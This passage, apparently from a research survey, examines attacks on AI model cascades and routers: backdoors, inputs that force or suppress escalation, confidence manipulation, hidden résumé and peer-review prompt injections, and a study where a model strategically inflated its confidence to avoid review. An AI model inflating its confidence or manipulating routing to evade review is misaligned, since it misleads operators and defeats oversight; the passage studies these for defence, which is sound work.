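The operator might not notice the backdoor in an ordinary test, because on questions without the phrase, the second router's accuracy fell by 0.2% and the third's by 4.8%. The main doubt about whether the backdoor is practical is how much false data it needs. If a training set contained 30,000 simple questions, the attacker would have to supply 3,000 of them, which is possible on an open website but might attract attention.

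Lin and colleagues conclude that the first kind of router, which has no trained parameters, is the most robust. This holds for backdoors and for their own direct attack, but Shafran and colleagues attacked the same kind of router with full knowledge of how it worked and made it escalate at least 90% of the questions it would otherwise have sent to the cheap model. A router that is hard to poison can therefore still be easy to mislead once it is running.

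### Lowering stated confidence

Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's verbal confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) replaced words with synonyms, added typos, and swapped or removed words while trying to preserve the meaning. They also tested adding adversarial text to the model's general instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals but must see the stated confidence to find changes that lower it.

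The largest fall in average confidence was 30%, but typical falls were much smaller. Across three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence, synonym substitution lowered average confidence by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, and a mixture of word-level changes lowered it by 7.6. Successful attacks took about ten attempts per question on average.

Whether such a fall forces escalation depends on where the confidence starts. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell only from 96.3 to 95.6 when it gave just an answer and a confidence score. When it also stated its confidence in each step of its reasoning, the average fell from 85.2 to 71.1. With a threshold of 80, the first change would have little effect on routing, while the second would probably send many more questions to the large model.

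The small model often changed its answer too. Synonym substitution changed 22% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. The mixture of changes altered 42% and 74%, and in some settings every right answer changed. If a customer alters a question to get the large model but the confidence doesn't fall below the threshold, the customer gets the small model's answer to the altered question, which may be worse than its answer to the original.

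Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured drops in confidence are a poor guide to current models. The weakness itself is likely to last longer, because a model that states its confidence in words still bases that confidence on the text it reads.

### A larger bill or a safety problem

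In most quality cascades, forced escalation mainly costs the operator money, since the user gets an answer that is usually at least as good. The added cost depends on how many users force escalation. The experiments altered every test question, so a service would see the same increases only if every customer attacked it. In the support service described above, if 5% of customers' questions force escalation, the overall escalation rate rises from 15% to about 19% and the average cost from 4 units to 4.85.

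The operator may even get more right answers for the extra money. On MMBench, the attack on the Gemma cascade caused about 105 extra runs of the large model and produced 18 more right answers, or about six runs per additional right answer. The chatbot business in the earlier example counted one wrong answer as equal to twenty escalations, so by that standard it should have been escalating more questions even without an attack.

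Forced escalation becomes a safety problem when the second stage has limited capacity and other people depend on it. In a cascade that escalates 15% of ordinary cases, an attacker who adds 15 altered cases for every 100 ordinary ones doubles the second stage's work. If the cascade escalates only 5%, five altered cases are enough. Escalating fewer cases therefore saves more money but makes the second stage easier to flood. When the second stage is human review, genuine cases wait behind the attacker's, as with the decoys described earlier, and reviewers may reach them too late to prevent harm.

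A spending limit can cause the same harm even when the second stage is a model. Suppose a medical advice service allows 1,000 escalations a day and answers everything with its small model after that. An attacker can use up the allowance by noon without altering anyone else's questions. The small model then answers every question that afternoon, including those it can't answer reliably and the service would otherwise have escalated, such as a patient's question about two medicines.

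Another condition is that the second stage can do something the operator wanted to keep from this user. If a service relies on routing to keep suspicious cybersecurity questions on a weak model, forcing escalation gives an attacker the strong model's help. The danger is much smaller if the strong model has safeguards that don't depend on the router.

Escalation can also let through a prompt that would otherwise have been correctly blocked. In the cascade that Google DeepMind researchers tested on prompts about cyberattacks, the probe blocks the highest-scoring prompts and sends uncertain ones to a language model. If an attacker alters a prompt the probe would have blocked so that its score falls in the uncertain range, the prompt goes to the language model instead. The language model may well let it through, since on its own it missed more of the known jailbreaks than the probe did.

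The evidence for these dangers is still indirect. The experiments measured routing, confidence, accuracy and cost, but not harm to other users or the release of dangerous information. Shafran and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade a content filter by steering a request away from the model best able to recognise it, but they leave this for later work.

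## Inputs that prevent escalation

Altered inputs can also prevent escalation by making a wrong answer look certain or a harmful message look harmless. This is more dangerous than forcing escalation, because the weaker model's judgement becomes final, whereas a forced escalation still sends the case to a stronger model or a person. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) draws a similar distinction, treating attacks that raise uncertainty as a threat to a system's availability, because people start to disregard its outputs, and attacks that lower uncertainty as a threat to its integrity.

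The operator is also less likely to notice suppressed escalation, because it lowers the bill and the person who altered the input is unlikely to complain. As with any missed escalation, there is no second answer to compare with the first.

### Where a cascade's extra errors come from

Suppressed escalation does harm only if a later stage would have handled the case better. Sun and colleagues turn this into a formula for how much less accurate a cascade is than its last model would be if it answered everything:

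cascade's error rate − last model's error rate = sum over earlier stages of (share of cases stopped there) × (that stage's error rate on them − last model's error rate on them)

Every case stops at exactly one stage. Both systems give the same answer on cases that reach the last model, so only cases that stop earlier can affect the comparison.

An attacker can therefore increase the extra error either by making more cases stop early or by widening the gap between the early model's error rate and the last model's on the cases that stop. For example, the attacker can widen the gap by making the early model give wrong answers where the last model would have been right.

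One of the cascades that Sun and colleagues attacked shows both effects. It classified headlines about gold using GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and Microsoft's much larger Phi-3-medium. A small language model called the decision module read each headline and GPT-2's answer, then either accepted the answer or escalated the headline to Phi-3-medium. The attacker added a short text to each of 200 headlines. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the reported accuracy and escalation rates.

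| | Normal headlines | Altered headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first stage | 90 | 158 |
| GPT-2 right on those | 80 | 13 |
| Phi-3 would have been right on those | 76 | 93 |
| Gap in error rates on those | −4 points | +51 points |
| Extra error of the whole cascade | −2 points | +40 points |

The cascade would still have been slightly more accurate than Phi-3 alone if the attack had stopped more headlines at GPT-2 but left the gap at −4 points. If the attack had widened the gap while 45% of headlines stopped as before, the extra error would have been about 23 points. The two effects are hard to separate because the attack mostly stopped headlines that GPT-2 had got wrong.

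### Attacking the model and the deferral rule together

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that earlier work on cascades mostly used clean inputs similar to the training data. Sun and colleagues tested 33 two- and three-stage cascades on altered inputs from nine datasets. The tasks included classification, question answering and arithmetic.

In the gold-headline cascade, accuracy fell from 78% to 21% (23% in a second set of runs, used for the table above). Phi-3 alone was still right on 63% of the same altered headlines, and routing at random between the two models would have given a cascade accuracy of about 40%. The decision module is correct when it accepts a right answer or escalates a wrong one. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 18%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

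The attacker in this test had full access to GPT-2 and the decision module. The next table shows how accurate the cascade was, depending on which of these two components the added text was designed to mislead, on each of five datasets.

| Target of the added text | Gold headlines | Court rulings | Film reviews | News topics | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 78% | 71% | 82% | 78% | 61.5% |
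| None (random text) | 69.5% | 65.5% | 74.5% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-2 only | 69% | 66.5% | 72% | 68% | 57% |
| Decision module only | 46.5% | 48.5% | 63% | 56.5% | 41% |
| Both | 23% | 21% | 24% | 19.5% | 16.5% |

Misleading GPT-2 alone did little more damage than random text, because the decision module sent many of the new mistakes to Phi-3, which corrected them. Misleading the decision module alone did considerably more damage, and the combined attack did far more than either. The court rulings and film reviews have two possible labels, so guessing would be right about half the time, but the attacked cascade was right less than a quarter of the time.

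A better small model didn't prevent this. Accuracy on news topics fell from 91.5% to 25.5% in a cascade with the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the first stage and a larger Phi model as the second. The largest reduction that Sun and colleagues report is 84.6% of the starting accuracy, which matches a fall from 81% to 12.5% on reading-comprehension questions in a three-stage cascade.

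The attacked cascades also looked more efficient. On the gold headlines, the combined attack cut computing cost by 46% and average time per headline from 4.8 to 2.5 seconds. An operator might notice the escalation rate falling from 55% to 21% if every input were altered, but the overall rate would hardly change if only one input in a hundred were.

Random text lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that cascades are inherently vulnerable, but their tables don't show how much the same random text would hurt the strong model alone. Some or all of this loss might therefore be unrelated to routing.

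### Transfer to commercial models

An outsider usually can't inspect a company's models or deferral rule. Sun and colleagues therefore prepared text using one cascade of open models, then added it to inputs for other cascades, including three that called commercial models through an API.

| First and last models | Cascade, normal | Cascade, altered | First model alone, altered | Last model alone, altered |
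|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 76% | 75% | 87% |
| Grok 3 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 74.5% | 71% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91% | 75.5% | 72% | 89% |

These falls are smaller than those in the full-access tests but still large. With 200 test cases, the first cascade's fall of 17.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 24 points if the two results are treated as separate samples. ChatGPT-4o alone lost 7.5 points, from 94.5% to 87%, so less than half of the cascade's loss would have happened without the cascade.

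The altered inputs removed nearly all the benefit of the expensive model. The first cascade was only one point more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, although it cost about 50% more to run. However, the decision module in all three cascades was a small open model that the researchers trained, so the results don't show how well a commercial provider's own deferral rule would resist these inputs.

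Sun and colleagues also suggest that adding stages creates more weaknesses, but their results are mixed. In four pairs of cascades with the same first model, last model and type of decision module, adding a middle model raised accuracy under attack by 8.5 to 9.5 percentage points in three pairs and lowered it from 43% to 13% in the fourth. A middle stage gives the attacker another decision module to mislead, but it can also correct some of the first model's errors.

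### Are cascades inherently weaker?

Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is less accurate than its strongest model even without an attack. They assume that the last model is at least as accurate as each earlier model on the cases that stop at that earlier model, and more accurate on at least one of these groups. Every term in the formula is then zero or positive, and at least one is positive.

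The conclusion follows from the assumption, but in a two-stage cascade the two are equivalent. The sum has only one term, so the cascade is less accurate than the last model exactly when the last model is more accurate on the inputs that stop at the first model. The claim therefore depends on how often this is true in practice.

A small loss of accuracy seems to be common in cascades, but it isn't inevitable. On four of the datasets in the earlier table, the cascade was 0.5 to 1 point less accurate than Phi-3 alone. On the gold headlines, however, the cascade was right 78% of the time without an attack, and Phi-3 alone was right 76% of the time. That is a difference of only four headlines in 200, so it is weak evidence that the cascade was better. But FrugalGPT also beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines about gold, because the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong.

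A good deferral rule tries to make the assumption false. The optimal rule described earlier stops a case only when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by no more than c, the price of an escalation. On the stopped cases, the gap in error rates can then be at most c, so

extra error ≤ c × share of cases stopped

If c is 0.05 and the cascade stops 85% of cases before the last model, the cascade is at most 4.25 percentage points less accurate than that model. If escalation is free (c = 0), the cascade is never less accurate. Real rules use imperfect estimates and can do worse, but the operator normally accepts some loss of accuracy for a lower bill.

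The argument is stronger when someone attacks the cascade, because the attacker can influence which inputs stop before the last model. In every transfer test that Sun and colleagues report, the cascade was less accurate on altered inputs than its last model alone. This comparison favours the last model, because the added text was designed to mislead the early components. A fair test would also attack the last model directly. When the last model was a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, text prepared for other models cut its accuracy alone from 85% to 51% and the cascade's to 45.5%, so most of the cascade's loss would have occurred even if the last model had handled every input.

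The comparison is still realistic for an attacker who can study small open models but not the strong closed one. The cascade then gives the attacker an easier model to mislead and a way to make that model's answer final. If the attacker can already mislead the strong model, the cascade may add little risk or even reduce it, because inputs that the small model answers correctly without escalating never reach the strong model.

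In a screening cascade whose first stage can only clear a case or escalate it, the claim is partly true without any assumption. Every harmful case that the first stage clears is a final miss, so

extra misses = share of harmful cases cleared × share of those that the second stage would have caught

If the first stage of a cascade only decides which cases to escalate, the cascade can't catch more harm than its second stage would if it saw every case. This limit doesn't apply if the first stage can also block cases itself, like the probe in the cascade that Google DeepMind researchers tested, because it may catch harm that the second stage would miss.

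### Attacks that leave the answer unchanged

The attacks described so far often change the first model's answer, but an attacker can also change only its confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, did this with image classifiers. They altered photographs very slightly to lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. The alterations could be smaller than in an ordinary attack because they didn't have to change the predicted category. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), attackers keep the labels unchanged so that the user won't notice the attack.

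An attacker who manipulates confidence scores can make a cascade less accurate than its first model alone. Suppose the first model is right on 80 of 100 cases, the cascade escalates the 20 with the lowest confidence, and the second model is right on 90% of the cases it receives. If those 20 are the first model's mistakes, the cascade gets 80 + 18 = 98 cases right. If the attacker reverses the confidence ranking, the cascade escalates 20 cases that the first model had right and gets only 60 + 18 = 78. The operator still pays for 20 escalations, and monitoring the first model's accuracy would not detect the attack because that accuracy is still 80%.

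Galil and El-Yaniv measured this with the average error rate among accepted images over all possible thresholds. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, this average rose from 7% to 46%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. A random confidence score would give about 24%, the classifier's overall error rate, so the altered score was much worse than random. In this test, the attacker had no access to the target network's internals but used ten other ResNet50 networks trained on the same data.

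SelectiveNet, a type of network trained to decide which images it should decline to classify, was also vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the network. For one version, which accepted about 78% of images, the attack raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%. That is higher than its error rate on all images (6.5%).

The attacks require knowing which answers are right, which would often be difficult. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could use a more accurate model as a guide. But some attackers don't need to know the right answers. In their example, someone who wants a lending company to go bankrupt could raise the model's confidence in its loan approvals and lower its confidence in its refusals.

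### The same attack on models that write answers

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended this kind of attack to models that give written answers to questions about images. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and rejected any change that altered even one character of the answer. They tested the attack on four open models, using three sets of questions and seven confidence scores, including answer-token probability and probes.

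Before the attack, the typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. An attacker who knew which answers were right reduced it to 0.09 or less, so wrong answers almost always scored higher than right ones. AUROC fell below 0.5, which is chance level, in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and score. For two of the scores, a second simulated attacker didn't know which answers were right and treated high confidence as a sign of a right answer. This attacker reduced AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46.

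The attack also affected an accept-or-defer threshold, which works like the deferral rule in a quality cascade. The threshold originally accepted 10% of wrong answers. In the worst case, the attack made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers to questions about which objects are in an image, the accuracy of one model's accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After adjusting for each model's usual error rate, an attack aimed directly at the threshold's score left the accepted answers less accurate than all the answers taken together, for every model and question set.

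An attacker can keep the answer unchanged and still alter the probabilities of other tokens, because the answer fixes only the most likely token at each step. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues strictly limited how far all the probabilities could change, 62% of the effect on one probe remained. So checking that the answer and its token probabilities look normal may miss an incorrect probe score.

A separate model that judges the answer was harder to mislead, but only while the attacker had no access to it. Its average AUROC was 0.66 on normal images and 0.57 on images designed to mislead the answering model. The average fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the judge and see its scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access.

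With longer answers of roughly 25 to 100 tokens, the attack still pushed answer-token probability below chance on all four models, but two trained probes stayed above chance on two of the models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't explain why those two models were more resistant.

The main practical limit is that the attacker needs access to the answering model's internals. The attacker also has to prepare each image separately and can't reuse the result on another model. By contrast, the border that Liu and colleagues used to force escalation works around any image, because lowering confidence on every image is simpler than reversing a confidence ranking while preserving every answer. There is also less evidence for text-only models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite one study that planted a backdoor in a model to change its uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, and another in which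 changes to the prompt made confidence scores worse at ranking answers. Neither study kept a complete written answer unchanged.

### Harmful requests that routers send to weaker models

Routers sometimes send a request to the weaker model even when nobody has tried to influence the routing. The peer-reviewed study *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested several routers on 50 harmful requests written in plain language, without any text designed to mislead the router. The table shows the share that each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

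| Router | Sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Open-source, compact profiles of questions and models | 4% |
| Open-source, small language model (BERT) | 8% |
| Open-source, larger language model | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, two Llama 3 models | 69% |
| Amazon Bedrock, two Claude models | 10% |

With so few requests, the percentages are imprecise. The 4% is two requests, and the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%. But three of the five routers clearly sent harmful requests to the weaker model more often than random choice would have. Kassem et al. and Sun et al. both found that safeguards fail more often when a weaker model can give the final answer.

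The routers' choices seem to depend partly on a request's subject. The three open-source routers sent 92% to 100% of very simple programming questions to the stronger model, although the weaker model could answer them just as well. They were trained on people's ratings of pairs of answers, which doesn't require them to treat harmful requests as difficult. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests that one router sent to the weaker model closely resembled questions in the router's training data. This points to the training data as the cause, but the paper also says that most of the similar training examples favoured the stronger model, which is inconsistent with that. One possible explanation is that raters preferred a weak model's answer to a strong model's refusal, but the study didn't test this.

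How much this matters depends on the pair of models. The open-source routers chose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and an early version of Mistral 7B, which had far weaker safeguards. The gap may be much smaller between two models from one developer that have had similar safety training. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and Amazon may have changed its routers since. The problem can persist with newer models, because a router that only predicts which model will give the better answer doesn't account for which model is best able to refuse a short, plainly worded harmful request.

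## How people and models respond to a known routing rule

Most of the attacks described so far require technical skill, and many require access to a model's internals. People who know roughly what the first stage looks for can respond in simpler ways, such as adding a keyword to a job application. A model that reports its own confidence may also adapt to the rule if its training rewards confidence reports that avoid review.

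### Gaming a score or improving what it measures

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, which means using methods that break no rules but give an unintended advantage. Parents who read with their child would instead improve the ability that the number of books is supposed to indicate.

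Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects respond this way. In the basic model, a designer publishes a classifier, and each applicant can then change their features at a cost, which they do if acceptance is worth more to them than the cost. The designer wants to classify applicants correctly by their original features, so every change counts as gaming.

Suppose people with a credit score of at least 60 repay their loans, and a lender approves everyone who scores 60 or more. If gaming the score costs $10 a point and a loan is worth $100 to an applicant, anyone with a true score above 50 can profitably reach 60. The lender can correct for this by raising the cut-off to 70, which only people with a true score above 60 can profitably reach. But applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 now have to game the score to get a loan they would repay, and the lender rejects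 any who refuse.

This example is easy because every score has a fixed cost. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible classifier for costs of this kind. They also prove that, under a standard assumption, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable for general costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding a classifier that is only locally optimal.

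Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection, because outsiders can often work it out from the decisions, as Tang and colleagues did with routers. Using features that people can't fake without effort or loss helps more. For example, a spammer who removes the link to malware from a message also removes the reason for sending it. In tests on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' classifier accounted for this effort or loss and beat a standard one even when there was little gaming. However, they simulated the gaming, so the tests don't show how real spammers would have responded.

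If a screening cascade escalates fewer messages after senders learn the rule, it could mean that they are sending fewer scams or that they are disguising them better. Random checks of the cleared messages would show which.

### Passing two tests one at a time

A sequence of tests can be easier to game than the same tests applied together. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an applicant who has two features, such as her use of credit and her savings.

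An applicant can be plotted as a point on a graph, with credit use on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis. She starts at (0, 0), and the effort of a change equals the distance she moves. The first test requires savings of at least 0.25 plus three quarters of her credit use, so she passes if she is on or above a line that slopes up to the right. The second requires credit use of at least 1, so she passes if she is on or to the right of a vertical line. The two lines cross at (1, 1).

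If the lender applies both tests at once, her shortest route is straight to the crossing point, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the lender applies them one after the other, she can move up to (0, 0.25) to pass the first test, then right to (1, 0.25) to pass the second, for a total distance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. At (1, 0.25) she would fail the first test, which requires savings of 1 there, but the lender doesn't apply it again.

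Cohen and colleagues call this a zig-zag strategy and prove that there is no limit to how much it can save. Suppose the first test's line starts one unit above the applicant, the second test's line starts one unit below her, and the two meet 300 units to her right. She has to be above the first line to pass the first test and below the second line to pass the second. To satisfy both at once she would have to move 300 units, but she can pass them in turn by moving up one unit and then down two, for a total of three.

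The result assumes that each test is a straight-line rule and that the applicant knows all the tests and their order. It also assumes that she can change her features between tests, and that she is truly qualified only if her original features pass every test. Zig-zagging doesn't help if more of every feature is always better, because a change made to pass one test then never hurts her on another. With two tests, it also doesn't help if the region that passes both has an angle of 90 degrees or more where the lines meet.

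The proposed remedy is to make every test stricter by an applicant's full budget. If that budget is 1.25, the second test requires credit use of 2.25 instead of 1, and the line for the first test moves 1.25 units in the stricter direction. Cohen and colleagues prove that no unqualified applicant can then pass, and that under mild conditions no other set of straight-line tests with this property accepts more qualified applicants. The stricter tests put people who only just qualify at a large disadvantage. For example, an applicant who starts at (1, 1) would use her whole budget on the first test and fail the second.

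The zig-zag result applies to a cascade if the screened party can change the case between stages and each stage checks only the current version. For example, an online seller might pass an automatic check and then rewrite the shop page before a human inspects it. The operator can remove this advantage by rerunning the first check on the final version.

Most cascades judge one fixed input, such as a mammogram or a message, so nobody can zig-zag by changing it between stages. The acceptance rules also differ, because Cohen and colleagues' applicant has to pass every test, while a scammer in a screening cascade succeeds as soon as the first stage clears the message.

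### Hidden text in job applications

Many employers use software to rank applications and have recruiters read the top-ranked ones. This is a cascade in which the applicant wants to reach the second stage. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a British recruiter who found a line of white text at the bottom of a résumé telling ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and call the applicant exceptionally well qualified. The applicant, who had got the idea from TikTok, said, "You just need that first chance," but he didn't get the job.

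The best evidence on how common this is comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can read but people can't see, and flagged 2,030 (about 1%). A manual check suggested that about 86% of such flags were correct. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

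More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills. Only about 140, or roughly one résumé in 1,400, contained instructions to a model. Résumés already contained hidden keywords in 2019, when the likely target was ordinary keyword search. Some applicants may not have known about the hidden text, because it can come with a template. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore show that people try to influence the first stage, but that they give instructions to a language model much less often than the news stories suggest.

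The researchers chose, for ethical reasons, not to test whether the hidden text worked, according to Kingery (2026) in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. In one apparent success reported by The New York Times, a graduate got one interview from about 60 ordinary applications and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but she sent the second set later, and people who succeeded may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Another applicant got five interviews, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the prompt. Max Leaming of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup told The Independent that the odds of success had become "incredibly slim", although his firm has an interest in discouraging the practice.

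Controlled experiments show that added text can change a ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten made-up résumés with equal experience for an IT support job. They gave one résumé an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first. The table shows how many places that résumé rose on average.

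| Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Instruction | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Moving a résumé from a random position to the top would raise it 4.5 places on average, so DeepSeek-V3.2 put the altered résumé at or near the top almost every time. When half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini.

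The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost disappeared when about 80% of them did. This follows from ranking, since ten candidates can't all be first. A cascade that escalates a fixed share of cases would have the same protection, but one with a fixed cut-off would not. If a sentence adds 0.2 to a résumé's score, every applicant within 0.2 of the cut-off can use it to get through, and the recruiters receive all the extra résumés.

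### Hidden text in papers under review

Researchers have tried similar methods on AI systems that help review scientific papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) that contained hidden instructions to an AI reviewer. Some instructions were just to give a positive review, while others set out a detailed evaluation framework. A search in July 2025 found no such text in published papers, but authors could have removed it after review.

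At least one of these prompts probably did little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a prompt from a real preprint that asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model mentioned negatives anyway, and it rated the paper very highly even without the prompt. Other hidden instructions have raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses mentioned across several AI review systems in controlled studies, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research.

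Authors can get the same effect without hidden text. In a study described in the same review, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. Such rewriting fits Hardt and colleagues' definition of gaming more closely than a hidden command does, because journals allow authors to improve their prose. It is also harder to police, since a clearer paper may deserve a slightly better review.

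None of these studies shows that hidden text changed an actual decision to publish a paper.

### When a model's report decides whether it is reviewed

A model that states its own confidence can influence routing without changing the input. Proper scoring rules reward honest reports, but only if nothing else depends on the report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain is above a threshold. A weather forecaster related to the owner of the indoor venue gains by exaggerating the chance of rain.

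Suppose a model has a true chance p of being right and avoids review if it reports at least t. Under squared-error scoring, reporting t instead of p raises the expected penalty by (t − p)². If avoiding review earns a bonus b, inflating the report therefore pays when

b > (t − p)², or equivalently p > t − √b

The model has no reason to report more than t, because a larger exaggeration brings a larger penalty and the same bonus. With t = 0.8 and b = 0.04, the square root of b is 0.2, so the model does best by reporting 0.8 whenever p is between 0.6 and 0.8. At p = 0.7, for example, the penalty is 0.01 and the bonus is 0.04. If the true chances are spread evenly over this range, only 70% of the answers with inflated reports are right.

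| Bonus for avoiding review | True chances reported as 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.75 to 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 to 0.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 to 0.8 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 to 0.8 |

Even a small bonus has a large effect because squared error barely penalizes small exaggerations. The bonus can also be unintentional. Reports that avoid review earn more reward if training gives no credit for answers that a reviewer replaces, or if users give higher ratings to answers that arrive immediately.

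An operator who knows the bonus can correct for it by raising the threshold, much as Cohen and colleagues make each test stricter. With a bonus of 0.04, requiring a report of 1 to avoid review restores the intended routing, because the model gains from reporting 1 only when p is above 0.8. Raising the threshold can't correct for a larger bonus because no report can be higher than 1. Boutilier instead compensates the forecaster for the lost benefit. Here, the operator would add b to the reward whenever the model's report sends a case to review, so that avoiding review gains nothing. This requires a good estimate of b, since even an uncorrected bonus of 0.01 inflates reports by up to 0.1.

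A yes-or-no choice about whether to answer is less sensitive to such a bonus than a confidence report scored by squared error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that state a confidence target t, give 1 point for a right answer, subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and give 0 for "I don't know". With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.8. Suppose "I don't know" sends the question to review, and the operator divides all the points by 5 so that a right answer scores 1 more than a wrong one. A bonus of 0.04 for answering then lowers the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.76, while the same bonus under squared error lowers it to 0.6.

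### Evidence of inflated reports

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested a language model that had an incentive to exaggerate its confidence. A user sees the model's confidence report, then either pays it a fee to do a task or does the task herself. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge couldn't explain a false report. The model still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

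On real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own chance of success, the incentive made its reports less well calibrated and less informative. Arghal and colleagues calculate that in the game where the model knew its chances, its reporting would eliminate 68% of the benefit of delegating tasks. Most of that loss (71%) came from information that the reports no longer contained, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated couldn't recover it.

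They also prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If the user believed the model was always honest, she would treat a failure as bad luck, and the model could exaggerate without harming its reputation. When she has doubts, the model can lose future work by failing after a confident report, which gives it some reason not to exaggerate. A quality cascade removes much of that reason, because an answer that avoids review usually also avoids being checked. The incentive to exaggerate could therefore be stronger in a cascade, although the experiment didn't test one.

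The incentives in this experiment came from the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can exaggerate strategically when its instructions reward it for being trusted, but not that training produces the same habit. Damani and colleagues did train models and found that rewarding only right answers worsened calibration, but no reward in that training depended on avoiding review. The prediction that a bonus for avoiding review would teach a model to inflate its reports is therefore an inference from the formula. This prediction matters because developers increasingly train confidence directly. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such training the leading approach to getting more reliable responses, and lists deferral to a human or a stronger model as a use for the resulting scores.

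Overconfidence alone is not evidence of strategic reporting, because a model can be overconfident without gaining anything from it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with images. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, reported confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

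A better test would change the threshold and check whether the reports change with it. With a bonus of 0.04, the formula predicts that reports between 0.6 and 0.8 disappear when the threshold is 0.8, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 disappear when it is 0.7. If a cluster of reports at 0.8 moved with the threshold during training, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to avoid review. The cluster alone would be weak evidence, since models tend to report a few numbers repeatedly anyway.

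### Operators that feign uncertainty

The operator of a cascade can manipulate confidence too. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence on their applications, then puts those applications through a slow and demanding review. Many applicants give up, and regulators see fewer rejections. The researchers show that the method works technically.

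The Mirage attack trains the model normally on most cases. For the targeted group, it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers while keeping the right one slightly more probable. With two possible answers and the setting used for the loan data, the target is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. The model's answers stay accurate, but a confidence threshold of 0.8 would send the whole group to review.

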